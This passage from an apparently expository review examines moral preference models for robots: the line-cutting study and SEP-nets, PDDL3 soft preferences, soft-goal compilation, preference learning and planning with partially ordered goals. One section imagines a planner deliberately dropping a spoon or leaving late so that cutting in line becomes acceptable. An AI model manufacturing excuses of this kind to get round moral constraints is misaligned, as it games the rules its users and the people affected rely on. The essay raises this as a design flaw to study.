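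Awad and colleagues propose that the two systems also interact. People use fast thinking to apply the rule and slow thinking to work out when to override it. Sometimes they consider outcomes. Pushing someone breaks the rule against hitting people, but it is fine if it gets them out of the way of a speeding train. People can also consider what others would agree to. Taking coffee grounds from a colleague's desk breaks the rule against stealing, but it may be acceptable if she would consent, knowing that she might need some of yours another day.

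This second idea comes from contractualism, a family of theories that base morality on agreements from which everyone benefits. The study focuses on one version, universalization, which means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. If the result would be bad, anyone who does it is claiming a privilege that they couldn't extend to everyone else.

Universalization can distinguish between two requests to cut the deli line that each cause the same small delay. One extra soda might delay the line by half a minute, but if everyone who wanted a second drink went straight to the cashier, the people in line could wait a very long time. Dropped spoons are rare, so everyone who drops one can go to the front without much effect. The researchers classify universalization as slow thinking because it needs more information than a fixed rule does, including how often the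 situation comes up.

### How well the evaluations explain the verdicts

All the evaluations correlated negatively with the verdict, universalization most strongly. Awad and colleagues correctly interpret this to mean that people refused more often when they expected worse outcomes, but their stated coding of the verdict is reversed. If higher ratings mean that people are better off and a verdict of 1 means "acceptable", the correlations should be positive. They are negative because 1 stands for refusing.

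It is less clear whether people's evaluations shape their verdicts or the reverse. Someone may refuse the soda request because she expects chaos if everyone did the same, or she may dislike the request from the start and rate it badly for that reason. The two question orders could have helped separate these explanations, but the researchers found that order made no significant difference to the verdicts on any of the 25 scenarios. They conjecture that people had already gone through the evaluations in their heads. However, order would also make no difference if the evaluations played no part in the verdicts. A more telling check would be whether the ratings changed when people had already committed to a verdict, but the paper doesn't report one.

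The order comparison also has a statistical problem. The journal version describes the test as a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is for paired measurements, such as two answers from the same person. But the participants who gave their verdicts first and those who gave them last are different people. At the deli, the averages imply groups of 66 and 65, which can't be paired up. The usual test for separate groups is the rank-sum test, also called the Mann-Whitney test. In the 2022 version, Awad and colleagues cite Mann and Whitney for their "signed-rank" test, so they may have run the right test and misnamed it.

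The conclusion about order still holds. None of the 25 differences is significant at the 5% level when the published proportions are compared as separate groups. The largest is 14 percentage points, for the catering order. But the groups are so small that a real difference of ten points could easily go undetected.

The same doubt applies to comparisons between the three lines, and to comparisons between people who rated the same scenario differently. A paired test does suit comparisons between two reasons in the same line, because the same people judged both. That covers 102 of the 300 pairs of reasons, and some of these are informative:

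- The spoon and the soda got significantly different ratings on universalization and on the welfare of everyone in line. This fits the theory well.
- The water and the soda didn't differ significantly on any of the seven questions, yet 56% accepted the water and only 31% the soda.
- The traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes and the one whose flight leaves in three hours differed significantly on only two questions, the benefit to the person cutting and the likelihood of the scenario. Acceptance fell from 59% to 19%.

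The slow-thinking account has trouble explaining the second comparison. If people reached their verdicts by estimating outcomes or by universalizing, their estimates for the water and the soda should have been clearly different. A simple rule about whether the customer is buying something explains the difference in verdicts better, although that rule fails in other cases.

Comparing the two flight scenarios suggests that urgent need matters a great deal, as the diabetic example would also lead one to expect. The benefit to the person cutting changes between the two flights while the harm to others hardly does, and many people change their verdict. Awad and colleagues conclude instead that participants generally considered the harm to others and ignored the benefit to the person cutting. They base this on comparisons within each scenario, where people who saw a large benefit were about as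 likely to say yes as people who saw a small one. But most people who read about a flight in 20 minutes will agree that skipping the line would help, so their answers vary too little for these comparisons to show much.

The researchers also say that the reason for cutting influences every evaluation except the benefit to the person cutting, but their appendix contradicts this. The evaluation of this benefit differed significantly in 46% of the 300 pairs of reasons, more often than any other evaluation except likelihood.

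### The evidence for fast thinking

Awad and colleagues see signs of fast, rule-based thinking in two results. In one, the evaluations had no relationship to the verdict in some scenarios, which they interpret as people treating the rule as inviolable. The appendix suggests a simpler explanation. The universalization rating made no significant difference to the verdict in six scenarios (the spoon, the diabetic, the oven technician, the soap, the jacket in the bathroom and the aid), and at least 80% of participants accepted cutting in each of them. When nearly everyone accepts cutting, no rating can predict much, and those who accept it aren't treating "no cutting" as inviolable. In scenarios where most people did enforce the rule, such as the sandwich and the flight in three hours, the rating made a large difference.

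The researchers also compared the average verdicts between places, using four reasons from each line. The averages for the deli and the bathroom were about the same, while the airport's differed sharply from both. They infer that the place alone can settle the verdict without further thought, much as John always refuses at the airport.

But each reason appears in only one line, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the place from that of the reasons. When the person had no particular excuse, acceptance was similar in all three lines, at 21% for the sandwich, 25% for the bathroom and 19% for the flight in three hours. The airport stands out because none of its excuses got more than 59%. People may be stricter at airports, or a crying baby may be a weaker excuse than low blood sugar. Asking about the same excuse in all three lines would help settle this.

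### What an SEP-net adds to a CP-net

In John's CP-net, the place, the time and his answer were all variables of the same kind. An SEP-net has three kinds:

- Scenario variables describe the situation, such as the place and the reason for cutting. They have finite lists of values and no parents, and nobody has preferences over them.
- Evaluation variables represent what a person estimates when thinking about the situation, such as how much worse off the last person in line would be. Their parents can be scenario variables or other evaluation variables.
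- Preference variables work as in an ordinary CP-net, with a table that ranks their values. Variables of any kind can be their parents.

Each evaluation variable X has a set of possible evaluations, Eval(X), and an evaluation function ef_u for every combination u of its parents' values. In the 2022 version, the function estimated the evaluation itself. In the journal version, it turns an evaluation j into a number between 0 and 1, so something outside the function has to supply j.

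One outcome ranks above another only if both describe the same scenario and, in both, the evaluation variables have the values that the evaluation functions give them. The first must also have better values for the preference variables, according to the CP-net that those variables form on their own. Outcomes from different scenarios are therefore incomparable. To find the best outcome, an algorithm fixes the scenario, computes the evaluation variables and then picks the highest-ranked preference values.

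This removes the odd priority in John's CP-net, which ranked being on time and answering wrongly above being late and answering rightly. In an SEP-net, the time would be a scenario variable, so no preference about it could outrank the moral verdict. However, the net would also omit John's wish to be punctual.

The restriction to one scenario at a time also makes it hard to compare requests from different scenarios. Suppose the diabetic and the customer who dropped his spoon reach the front of the line together. Most people would find it easy to rank their requests. An SEP-net can classify both as acceptable, but it can't rank one above the other unless someone adds a scenario in which both people ask at once.

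Awad and colleagues use the net's arrows to represent fast and slow thinking. An arrow directly from a scenario variable to the preference variable stands for a fast judgement, and a path through an evaluation variable stands for a slow one. In the net they built from their data, the scenario variables are the reason for cutting and the place, and the single preference variable is the verdict. Every evaluation variable except the benefit to the person cutting has an arrow to the verdict, which makes six of the seven. The place also has a direct arrow to the verdict.

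### One request through the net

The researchers built two versions of this net. The simpler one, SEP-Table, is easy to follow by hand. It sorts the ratings for each evaluation question into four groups, from lowest to highest. For every reason, question and group, it stores the verdict that most people in that group gave. With 25 reasons, six questions and four groups, it stores up to 600 verdicts.

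Suppose a participant called Carla is at the deli and a customer wants a refill of tap water. She rates the effect on the whole line at −5, on the first person at −15, on someone in the middle at −3 and on the last person at 0. She thinks things would be quite bad if everyone did it, so she rates universalization at −30. She puts the likelihood at 85. She also rates the benefit to the customer, but the net doesn't use that rating.

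SEP-Table looks up how other people with similar ratings judged the same request. Carla's −30 puts her in the lowest group for universalization, which runs from −50 to −25. If most people in that group refused the water, universalization counts as a vote for refusing. Her −15 for the first person also falls in the lowest group, and her 0 for the last person falls in the second lowest. Each of the six evaluations counts as one vote, and the majority wins.

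If the votes split three to three, SEP-Table predicts the more common verdict for the place. At the deli, people accepted about 62% of all requests, so it predicts that Carla will accept this one. At the airport they accepted only 48%, so it would predict a refusal after a tie there. The place directly affects the prediction only when the slow evaluations are tied, despite the emphasis on fast thinking about the place.

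The other version, SEP-SVM, replaces the stored verdicts with support vector machines (SVMs), a standard method for learning a boundary between two classes. It trains a separate SVM for each combination of evaluation question and reason.

### The prediction test

Awad and colleagues compared both nets with four general-purpose methods. A random forest combines many decision trees, and XGBoost builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The other two were a single SVM and VORACE, here a group of 100 neural networks that vote. Every method predicted a participant's verdict from the place, the reason and the participant's evaluations. The researchers split the data into five parts and tested the methods on each part after training them on the other four. They left all methods at their default settings.

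| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall | Training time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 0.787 | 0.733 | 0.782 | 0.691 | 22 |
| XGBoost | 0.787 | 0.731 | 0.782 | 0.687 | 109 |
| SEP-SVM | 0.783 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 0.665 | 259 |
| Random forest | 0.765 | 0.712 | 0.740 | 0.686 | 303 |
| VORACE | 0.717 | 0.662 | 0.669 | 0.655 | 181,955 |
| SVM | 0.712 | 0.649 | 0.670 | 0.630 | 6,157 |

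Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Precision and recall are calculated for one of the two verdicts, and F1 combines them. The published figures are consistent only if that verdict is refusal, which makes up about 42% of the answers. SEP-Table's recall of 0.691 therefore means that it identified 69% of the refusals. About one in five of its predictions that a person would accept the cutting were wrong, which is the most important error for a robot deciding whether to cut in line.

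The researchers describe their nets as slightly better than XGBoost. In a 2025 summary, Awad and colleagues write in the abstract that their model outperforms standard methods, but in the results they write that it matches XGBoost in accuracy. "Matches" is the better description, because the two accuracies are the same to four decimal places and the F1 scores differ by 0.002, while each method's scores vary by about 0.04 from one part of the data to another. SEP-Table trains faster, in 22 milliseconds rather than 109, but with a dataset this small the difference is too short to notice.

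Someone who ignored the evaluations and always guessed the majority verdict for each scenario would be right about 72% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because it is calculated from the same answers it predicts. Even so, the single SVM and VORACE do no better, so beating them means little. Awad and colleagues suggest that SEP-SVM beats the single SVM because it trains a separate function for each kind of case. That may be right, but the single SVM was also untuned, which makes it a poor benchmark.

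SEP-Table beats the majority guess by about seven percentage points because it uses each participant's own ratings. When two people disagree about the same request for water, their ratings help to predict who will say no. But a machine at the deli wouldn't have those ratings. It would have to estimate them or ask each person six questions about the request, and if it could ask questions, it could just ask whether the request was acceptable. The test doesn't show whether a machine could estimate the ratings.

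The test also gives the SEP-net an advantage over XGBoost, because the researchers chose the net's structure by analysing the whole dataset, including the answers they later held back for testing. The advantage is probably slight, since they had only seven evaluations and a few scenario variables to choose from, but it matters because the two models tied.

### A reason that isn't on the list

The test used the same 25 scenarios as the training, so it couldn't show how the nets handle a new one. In the 2022 version, Awad and colleagues mention a case that would test this. Someone has fallen off a bike outside the deli, and a person helping them comes in to buy a bottle of water. Most people would presumably let the helper go first, even if they had never thought about such a case.

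As built, neither SEP-net can evaluate this request, because each evaluation function is specific to one reason and nobody in the training data rated or judged this one. Carla could rate the helper's request on all seven scales, but there would be no stored verdicts to compare her ratings with and no SVM trained to use them. If every vote is missing, only the tie-break for the place is left. That would let the helper through, but also someone who wanted to show the cashier holiday photos. At the airport, the tie-break would refuse everyone with a new reason, including someone having a heart attack.

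This is a serious problem because Awad and colleagues wanted the net to describe the mechanism behind people's judgements. They chose lines partly because people judge new cases fairly consistently, which suggests that people don't just memorise exceptions. SEP-Table stores something closer to a list of exceptions, with some adjustment for how each person rates them.

The definition of an SEP-net doesn't require this. An evaluation function could depend on the place alone, or on no scenario variable at all. For instance, a single function for universalization could learn from all 25 scenarios that people usually refuse when they expect a disaster if everyone did the same. It could then apply to the helper as soon as someone supplied a rating. One could test such a net by leaving out each scenario in turn, training on the other 24 and predicting the missing one. The result would show how much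 of people's flexibility the evaluations capture, though accuracy might well fall because the water and the soda got such similar ratings.

### Limits the researchers acknowledge

Awad and colleagues point out that their net has only one preference variable, whereas real decisions may involve several. They worry that extra variables in each layer would make the model much more complex. With only one variable, the study also leaves most of what a CP-net can do unused. Each scenario has only two ranked outcomes, "acceptable" and "unacceptable", so there are no chains of flips and no trade-offs, and in practice the net is a yes-or-no classifier. SEP-nets remain untested for ranking richer options, such as letting the person in, asking the others in line first or fetching the spoon oneself.

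The net is also deterministic. The researchers set out to predict graded judgements, but for each person the net returns only yes or no, not how close the vote was. They suggest adding probabilities, as PCP-nets do. This would be especially useful for requests like the one for tap water, where 44% object and a machine given that figure might ask before going ahead.

The net also does not explicitly represent values such as fairness or altruism. A participant who would not let a friend of someone at the front cut the line may well be thinking about fairness, but the questionnaire only records how much worse off she thinks people would be. The researchers say that they could add a layer for such values, though defining and measuring them is hard. They expect other rules to require similar work, since each would need its own evaluation questions. For example, a question about the last person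 in line would not help someone decide whether an ambulance may enter a park.

Experts may also want to impose strict constraints, for example in health care. The researchers think SEP-nets could accommodate these, but concede that the semantics wouldn't be straightforward.

The researchers didn't collect demographic information, so nobody can check whether age, income or background explains some of the disagreement. And, as Awad and colleagues said in 2022, the work describes what people think is right, which may differ from what is right. A net that reproduced the verdicts perfectly would still turn away the customer who had just finished a 24-hour fast, because 69% of participants would. The researchers hope to turn such verdicts into preferences for automated planners, which have to choose a whole course of action.

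## Plans with soft preferences in PDDL3

An automated planner searches for a sequence of actions that achieves its user's goal. In classical planning, a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, such as "the robot is at the deli". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one containing every fact in the goal. If actions have costs, the best plan is the one with the lowest total cost.

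Only the goal and the costs matter when evaluating a plan. A plan in which the robot pushes past four people to fetch soup is therefore valid, and often the best one because it is quicker.

Planning researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is the standard notation of the International Planning Competition. For the fifth competition, Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, extended the language so that users could say more about which plans they like. Their version, PDDL3, lets a user state conditions on the whole series of states that a plan passes through. These are some of its operators, with examples for a queue:

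| Operator | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| at end φ | φ is true in the final state | the owner has soup |
| always φ | φ is true in every state | the robot is never ahead of someone who came first |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | the robot has asked the people in line |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | the robot occupies the cashier only once |
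| within t φ | φ is true at some point up to time t | the diabetic has sugar within five minutes |
| sometime-before φ ψ | if φ is ever true, ψ was true earlier | the robot reaches the front only after standing in line |

The last operator can separate the two travellers at airport security, one of whom had already been in line.

### Named preferences and the metric

A user can make any of these conditions hard or soft. A plan that violates a hard condition is invalid, while one that violates a soft condition, which PDDL3 calls a preference, is still valid but may score worse. The score comes from the metric, a formula that the planner minimises. The metric can include weighted terms for the plan's duration, its fuel use and the number of times it violates each named preference.

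Gerevini and Long give the example of someone who has three jobs to finish. She would also like a coffee break, preferably when everyone else takes theirs, and would like to review a paper. Every hour adds 5 penalty points, missing the sociable break adds 4, taking no break at all adds 2 and leaving the paper unreviewed adds 1. Doing only the jobs takes four hours and scores 27. Adding the review and a solitary coffee takes six hours and scores 34, and doing everything takes eight hours and scores 40. The best plan violates all three preferences because their penalties total only 7 points, less than the penalty for an hour and a half of her time.

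A metric like this gives every plan a number, so any two plans are comparable. Gerevini and Long considered setting priorities qualitatively but chose weights for the competition, where the organisers needed an unambiguous ranking. Planners for partially ordered goals need other methods.

Son and Pontelli (2005), in *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, developed an alternative language called PP, in which a user states desires about states, actions or whole courses of events and can rank them by importance. A logic program then searches for the plans that best satisfy them. Unlike the first version of PDDL3, PP can refer directly to actions. Son and Pontelli distinguish someone who doesn't want to call a taxi from someone who doesn't want any taxi near his home. The second person's desire fails even if a neighbour called the taxi. Similarly, a robot in a queue might be asked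 not to push in, or not to be ahead of anyone who arrived before it. If the people in line wave the robot forward, it can go ahead of them and still satisfy the first desire, but not the second.

### Four sodas and one diabetic

Suppose a robot serves customers at the deli, where waiting in line takes ten minutes. All the numbers in this example are invented. Cutting costs 10. Leaving a diabetic without sugar for more than five minutes costs 12, and leaving a customer without a soda for that long costs 3. In PDDL3, the preferences and metric could look like this:

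```
(preference no-cut (always (not (has-cut))))
(preference sugar (within 5 (has-sugar diabetic)))
(forall (?c - soda-drinker)
   (preference soda (within 5 (has-soda ?c))))

(:metric minimize (+ (* 10 (is-violated no-cut))
                     (* 12 (is-violated sugar))
                     (* 3  (is-violated soda))))
```

If only the diabetic needs something, the penalty is 10 for cutting in line and 12 for waiting, so the robot cuts. If instead one customer wants a soda, the penalty for waiting is only 3, so the robot waits. Both choices match the judgments of most participants in the line-cutting study. But if four customers want sodas and the robot can carry them all, the penalty is 12 for waiting and 10 for cutting once, so the robot cuts in line as it would for the diabetic.

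The study didn't test fetching four sodas at once, so we don't know how many people would object. Still, it would be strange if enough ordinary thirst could justify cutting in line as much as a medical emergency does. Part of the problem is that the penalty for cutting is fixed here, although four orders hold up the line longer than one. Adding a penalty for the delay would help, but the problem would return with a quick cashier and a large enough group of customers.

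The answer also depends on details that have little to do with ethics. Because "forall" is outside the soda preference, each customer without a soda counts as a separate violation. If it were inside, there would be a single preference that everyone gets a soda. The total penalty for leaving four customers thirsty would then be 3, and the robot would wait. But serving only three of the four would not reduce that penalty.

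The first line of the example has a similar problem. Once the robot has cut, it has violated "always not has-cut" and can't violate it again, so after cutting for the diabetic it could cut for any number of sodas with no further penalty. In PDDL3, a designer can instead attach the preference to the action of going to the front, so that every cut is penalized. The robot's carrying capacity then matters. With a tray for four sodas, it cuts once, incurring a penalty of 10 to avoid 12. With one free hand, it would incur a penalty of 10 for each soda to avoid 3, so it waits.

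One could also lower the weight on each soda. If no more than fifty people ever want one, any weight below 0.2 keeps their total under 10. This requires knowing the largest possible group, and Gerevini and Long describe the same difficulty with making a constraint outrank fuel or time. For time, they add 1 − 1/T to the metric, where T is the plan's duration. If the plan lasts at least one unit of time, this term lies between 0 and 1, so it can break ties but can't outweigh a constraint whose violation adds 1 to the metric.

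The same method works for sodas. If n customers go without one, the penalty can be 9 × (1 − 1/(n + 1)). This is 4.5 for one customer and 7.2 for four but never reaches 9, so no number of sodas can justify a cut with a penalty of 10. A lexicographic order, which always puts the rule above the sodas, would have the same effect without the formula.

### Soft goals as prices

With soft preferences, a planner must decide which goals to pursue as well as how to reach them. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2009) proved that, for preferences about the final state, an ordinary planner that minimises action costs can solve the same problems after a simple translation.

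Let u(p) be the value of achieving a soft goal p. The translation adds a new hard goal p′ for each soft goal, and two actions that can achieve it:

- collect(p) costs nothing, but the agent can take it only if p is true.
- forgo(p) costs u(p), and the agent can take it only if p is false.

The translation also adds an action called "end", which switches the problem from normal mode to end mode. The original actions work only in normal mode, while collecting and forgoing work only in end mode. The planner therefore has to finish its plan for the original problem first and then account for every soft goal, either by showing that it achieved the goal or by taking the penalty for missing it.

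Suppose the original plan π costs c(π). Its utility u(π) is the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus c(π). The translated plan π′ costs

c(π′) = c(π) + the value of all soft goals that π misses
= the value of all soft goals − u(π).

The total value of all soft goals is the same for every plan, so the lowest-cost plan for the translated problem always corresponds to the highest-utility plan for the original problem.

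The four-soda example can be modeled with "served in time" as a fact that stays true once the robot has made it true, and cutting as an action with a cost of 10. The soft goals are worth 12 in total. If the robot cuts, it achieves all four goals, so the utility is 12 − 10 = 2 and the translated cost is 12 − 2 = 10. If it waits, the utility is 0 and the translated cost is 12, because forgoing each of the four sodas costs 3.

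The translation also worked well in practice. Keyder and Geffner tested it on problems from the 2008 planning competition. The winner of the soft-goals track had found optimal plans for 71 of 180 problems, and an ordinary planner solved 78 of them after translation. Among planners that look for good plans without guaranteeing optimal ones, the ordinary planner LAMA found the best plan for at least 97 of 110 translated problems, compared with 34 for the strongest specialised planner on the originals.

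Keyder and Geffner extend the method to logical combinations of facts and to penalties for outcomes a user wants to avoid. Conditions on the whole course of a plan can be handled by adding facts that record what happened, such as "has cut", which stays true after the first cut. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) also note in *Goal Alignment* that such conditions translate into facts about the final state.

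Enough small benefits can outweigh a soft moral preference with a fixed weight, however large the weight. If a designer thinks that some wrongs should never be traded for benefits, those wrongs need hard constraints. But a hard ban on cutting also stops the diabetic, so the exceptions have to go into the conditions.

### Writing the context in

*Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) lists conditional preferences among the features a later version might add. But the language already allows a condition inside a preference. For example, Gerevini and Long (2005) include a preference that a package is insured if it is fragile. A designer could similarly write "if the reason is a soda, don't cut" and give violations of this preference their own weight.

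With a separate weight for each reason in the line-cutting study, this takes 25 conditional preferences. If the robot only has to follow the majority, it needs fewer. More than half of the participants accepted each of fifteen reasons, and fewer than half accepted each of nine others. About half accepted the remaining reason, a jacket left at check-in. Leaving that case aside, the designer could write nine preferences against cutting, one for each unacceptable reason, or a single preference against cutting without one of the fifteen acceptable reasons.

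The two versions give the same results for all 24 reasons but different results for any new one. Nine separate prohibitions would allow the robot to cut in line for a person helping an injured cyclist, but also for a customer who wants to show the cashier holiday photos. One prohibition with fifteen exceptions would stop both. A designer can choose which mistake the robot makes by default, but neither version would allow the first request and refuse the second.

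If reasons and places can combine freely, 25 reasons and three places give 75 contexts. Adding three yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person has already waited, raises the total to 600. As with CP-nets, one logical formula can cover many contexts that share a verdict. But if people object more strongly in some contexts than in others, each degree of objection needs its own weight.

Reasons can also overlap. The preference against cutting in line for sodas applies to a diabetic who wants one because he needs sugar, so the preference needs an exception. If he has glucose tablets in his pocket, that exception needs its own exception. The language can express all of this, but somebody has to write out each exception, because in PDDL3 an exception doesn't automatically override a more general condition.

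Context also doesn't stop small benefits from adding up. Suppose cutting for a diabetic now carries no penalty and cutting for sodas carries a penalty of 50. Each missing soda still adds a penalty of 3, so getting sodas for four customers no longer justifies cutting, but getting them for seventeen does.

### From verdicts to plans

Writing these preferences by hand is tedious, so the researchers who built the SEP-net propose generating them from their data. They want to turn the net from a classifier into a model that generates preferences in the notation planners use. A planner could then offer an agent several courses of action that respect its moral standards. They described this as work in progress in 2024 and don't appear to have published such a generator since.

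The data would be hard to convert into weights. In the study, 69% of participants refused the soda request and 44% refused the tap water request, but these figures measure how many people objected, not how strongly. Besides a weight for cutting, a planner needs a weight for leaving the person waiting, which is the 12 in the example above. Participants judged only whether cutting was acceptable, so the finding that 89% would let the diabetic go first doesn't provide that second weight.

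A deeper obstacle is that an SEP-net ranks outcomes only within one scenario, but a planner's actions can change the scenario. This is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.

Suppose the robot wants a soda for its owner and can drop a spoon at a cost of 1. Cutting in line to replace a dropped spoon costs 0, and cutting for a soda costs 50. The planner can have the robot drop a spoon, go to the front for a new one and order a soda while there, for a total cost of 1. In the SEP-net, "dropped a spoon" and "wants a soda" are different scenarios. The net correctly marks cutting as acceptable in the first and unacceptable in the second, but it cannot represent that moving from the second to the first on purpose is a trick.

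The same gap affects harmless plans. A robot that looks after a diabetic could put glucose tablets in his pocket every morning, so that he never has to cut in line for sugar. Most people would think this better than letting the emergency happen and then handling it acceptably. But the SEP-net can't rank the two plans, because one leads to the emergency scenario and the other avoids it.

A PDDL3 metric still ranks them all, because every plan has a total cost. Whoever translates the net into PDDL3 therefore has to add scenario comparisons that the net lacks. They could make the dropping action add a fact recording that the robot did it deliberately, and then penalise that fact. In Son and Pontelli's language, they could state a preference against the action directly. But a robot could manufacture an excuse in many other ways. For example, it could leave late for the airport so that its owner's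 flight departs in 20 minutes, which 59% of participants accepted as a reason to cut in line. Each trick needs its own preference unless the formalism can represent why the excuse arose.

### Where the weights come from

The planning competition's organisers supplied the preferences. For one test problem about buying and storing goods, Gerevini and Long show the metric, a formula with eleven weights ranging from 1 to 13. A person who wants a robot to help around the house can't be expected to write such a formula.

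One alternative is to show people plans and ask which they prefer. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi et al., 2024) tests this with a simulated robot that sets a table. The task is a hard constraint that the robot already knows. The soft constraints concern the order of the subtasks, how many cupboards and other receptacles the robot operates, and the state it leaves them in. A user sees ten pairs of plans and, for each pair, chooses one or says that neither is better. From these ten answers, a neural network predicts the user's preference for each of the three soft constraints.

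The users were simulated too, and the researchers varied how reliably they answered. In the noise model, a user is exponentially more likely to choose a plan the lower its cost. At the level that Narcomey and colleagues describe as typical, a user choosing between two plans whose costs differ by 1 would pick the better one about 73% of the time. These are the shares of cases in which a method got all three preferences right:

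| Simulated answers | Best neural network | Random choice among preferences that fit every answer |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Low noise | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Typical noise | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| High noise | 0.17 | 0.06 |

With perfect answers, ten questions are nearly enough to identify the user's preferences, and eliminating those that contradict the answers works better than the network. The network does better when there is noise, because one wrong answer can eliminate a true preference. But at the typical noise level, it still gets at least one of the three preferences wrong in almost four out of five cases. Narcomey and colleagues call the approach promising, but that seems true only for users who answer very reliably.

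The experiment also avoids the hardest part of the queue example. All three preferences have the same fixed importance, so the network learns what a user wants but not how much it matters. Narcomey and colleagues mention a user who wants the robot to leave cupboards closed and to handle them as little as possible. If the cupboards start out open, these preferences conflict, and only weights can determine which takes priority. Similarly, in the queue example, learning that someone dislikes cutting in line and wants a diabetic to get sugar doesn't reveal whether the weights should be 10 and 12 or 12 and 10.

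If the weights remain uncertain, the planner can offer the user several plans to choose from. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, note that people find it hard to state exact trade-offs, although a business traveller may know that a flight's duration matters much more to her than its price. They represent this partial knowledge as a probability distribution over the weights and search for a small set of plans that is likely to contain one the user wants. With no information about the user's preferences, the planner searches for plans that differ as much as possible in their actions, their states or the way one action makes another possible.

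For instance, suppose the value of a soda is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. With four sodas and a penalty of 10 for cutting in line, cutting is best if each soda is worth more than 2.5, which has a probability of one half. A good set of two plans would include one that cuts and one that waits, rather than two slightly different ways of cutting. This leaves the decision to the robot's user, but the people in line might also want a say.

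A user who knows exactly what she wants may still describe it badly, because what she says depends on what she thinks the robot can do. Mechergui and Sreedharan define a stated goal as misaligned with the user's true goal if the robot could carry out some sequence of actions that achieves the stated goal but not the true one.

In their example, a user asks for a cup of tea, and the robot makes it from the low-quality leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted the good leaves but didn't say so. Asking her whether she has left anything out may not help, because people rarely think to state what they take for granted, such as that tea should contain water. Instead, the robot can use a plan she suggests. She tells it to fetch a ladder, climb up and take the good leaves, not knowing that it can't climb ladders. The robot can't follow this plan, but it can work out the result she expects.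 In that imagined final state, the tea is made from good leaves and the ladder stands by the cupboard. Her true goal must be some part of this state, so the robot can ask which parts matter and then find its own way to achieve them.

A request for a soda has the same problem. An owner who assumes that the robot can only join the back of the line wouldn't think to forbid cutting, let alone dropping spoons. Her list of preferences would be complete only for the robot she has in mind. The method could uncover the missing preference if she described a plan in which the robot waits its turn. But Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the user and the robot describe the world with the same set of facts. If "has cut" isn't one of them, the robot can't ask about it.

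## Plans when some outcomes cannot be ranked

A PDDL3 metric scores every plan, so it ranks any two plans even when the user has no view about which is better. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) showed how a robot can plan without the missing comparisons when the results of its actions depend partly on chance. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) extended the method.

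A machine may be unable to rank some outcomes for several reasons. There may be too many pairs to ask about, as Kulkarni and Fu (2022) note in *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*. A robot that has lost contact with its server may have to act on the few preferences it knows. And some people can't or won't compare certain outcomes, such as harm to one person and the deaths of several, because they see no common basis for comparison. A partial order records these pairs in the same way as pairs nobody has asked about, although asking more questions can help only with the latter.

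### The small-improvement test

The earlier example of the friend's place in line used this test to tell incomparability from indifference. Let x be fairness to the strangers, y be holding the place, and x⁺ be fairness with ten seconds off the strangers' wait. If someone is torn between x and y and still torn between x⁺ and y, then x and y are incomparable for her.

The test assumes transitivity, which would require her to prefer x⁺ to y if she were indifferent between x and y. Someone convinced that all preferences are complete could take the same answers as evidence that hers aren't transitive. The test also can't distinguish a lack of preference from a preference she hasn't worked out yet.

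A planner needs to distinguish between two outcomes that are equally good and two that cannot be ranked. When someone is indifferent between two goals, Rahmani and colleagues merge them into one, "achieve either". If x and y cannot be ranked, merging them would be a mistake, because anything better than x would then also count as better than y.

### Bob's garden

The running example in both papers is a robot bee that pollinates Bob's tulips, daisies and orchids. Tulips are the shortest-lived, so Bob distinguishes four outcomes:

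- **Best:** tulips first, then at least one other type.
- **Pair:** two types, starting with daisies or orchids.
- **Tulips only.**
- **Worst:** only daisies, only orchids or nothing.

Bob prefers "best" to everything else and everything else to "worst", but he doesn't rank "pair" against "tulips only".

These outcomes depend on the order of events, so the researchers write them in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), a logic for statements about sequences that end. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators for "next" (○), "until" (U), "eventually" (◇) and "always" (□). With t, d and o for pollinating each flower, "best" is

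(¬d ∧ ¬o) U (t ∧ ○◇(d ∨ o)).

In words, the robot pollinates no daisies or orchids until it pollinates tulips, and at some later step it pollinates daisies or orchids. The same notation can distinguish the two travellers at airport security, since "was in line earlier" describes past events.

An algorithm then turns each formula into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a history one step at a time and changes state. The state it ends in shows whether the history meets the goal. Running all the automata side by side gives a combined state that shows which goals the history has met. For each combined state, the algorithm keeps only the most preferred of these goals, then groups the states that share the same ones. Bob's ranking applies to these groups, and the result is a preference automaton. Bob's has six states in four groups, and three of the states are in the "worst" group (nothing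 yet, only daisies and only orchids).

The 2024 rule for comparing histories can oddly rank a history that meets one goal above a history that meets both that goal and another. Under the rule, one history is at least as good as another if each of its most preferred goals is at least as good as some most preferred goal of the other. Suppose a robot can keep a promise, help a stranger or do both, and its owner finds the two goals incomparable. The rule ranks only keeping the promise strictly above doing both, because helping the stranger adds a goal that isn't at least as good as keeping the promise. Kulkarni and Fu's earlier rule makes the two histories incomparable, which is little better. A designer can avoid the problem by adding "do both" as a separate goal at the top of the ranking. The problem doesn't arise in the garden example because no history meets two of Bob's four descriptions.

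### Ranking policies instead of outcomes

The robot can't guarantee any particular outcome because its battery lasts only 12 steps, it can't pollinate in the rain, and it has to hide whenever a roaming bird enters its cell. The researchers model this as a Markov decision process, which specifies the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy specifies what the robot does in every situation, so each policy gives a probability for each of Bob's four outcomes, and comparing policies means comparing these probability distributions.

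A stochastic order extends a ranking of outcomes to a ranking of distributions. In the 2022 paper, Rahmani and colleagues use the weak order. Distribution P dominates Q if, for every outcome x,

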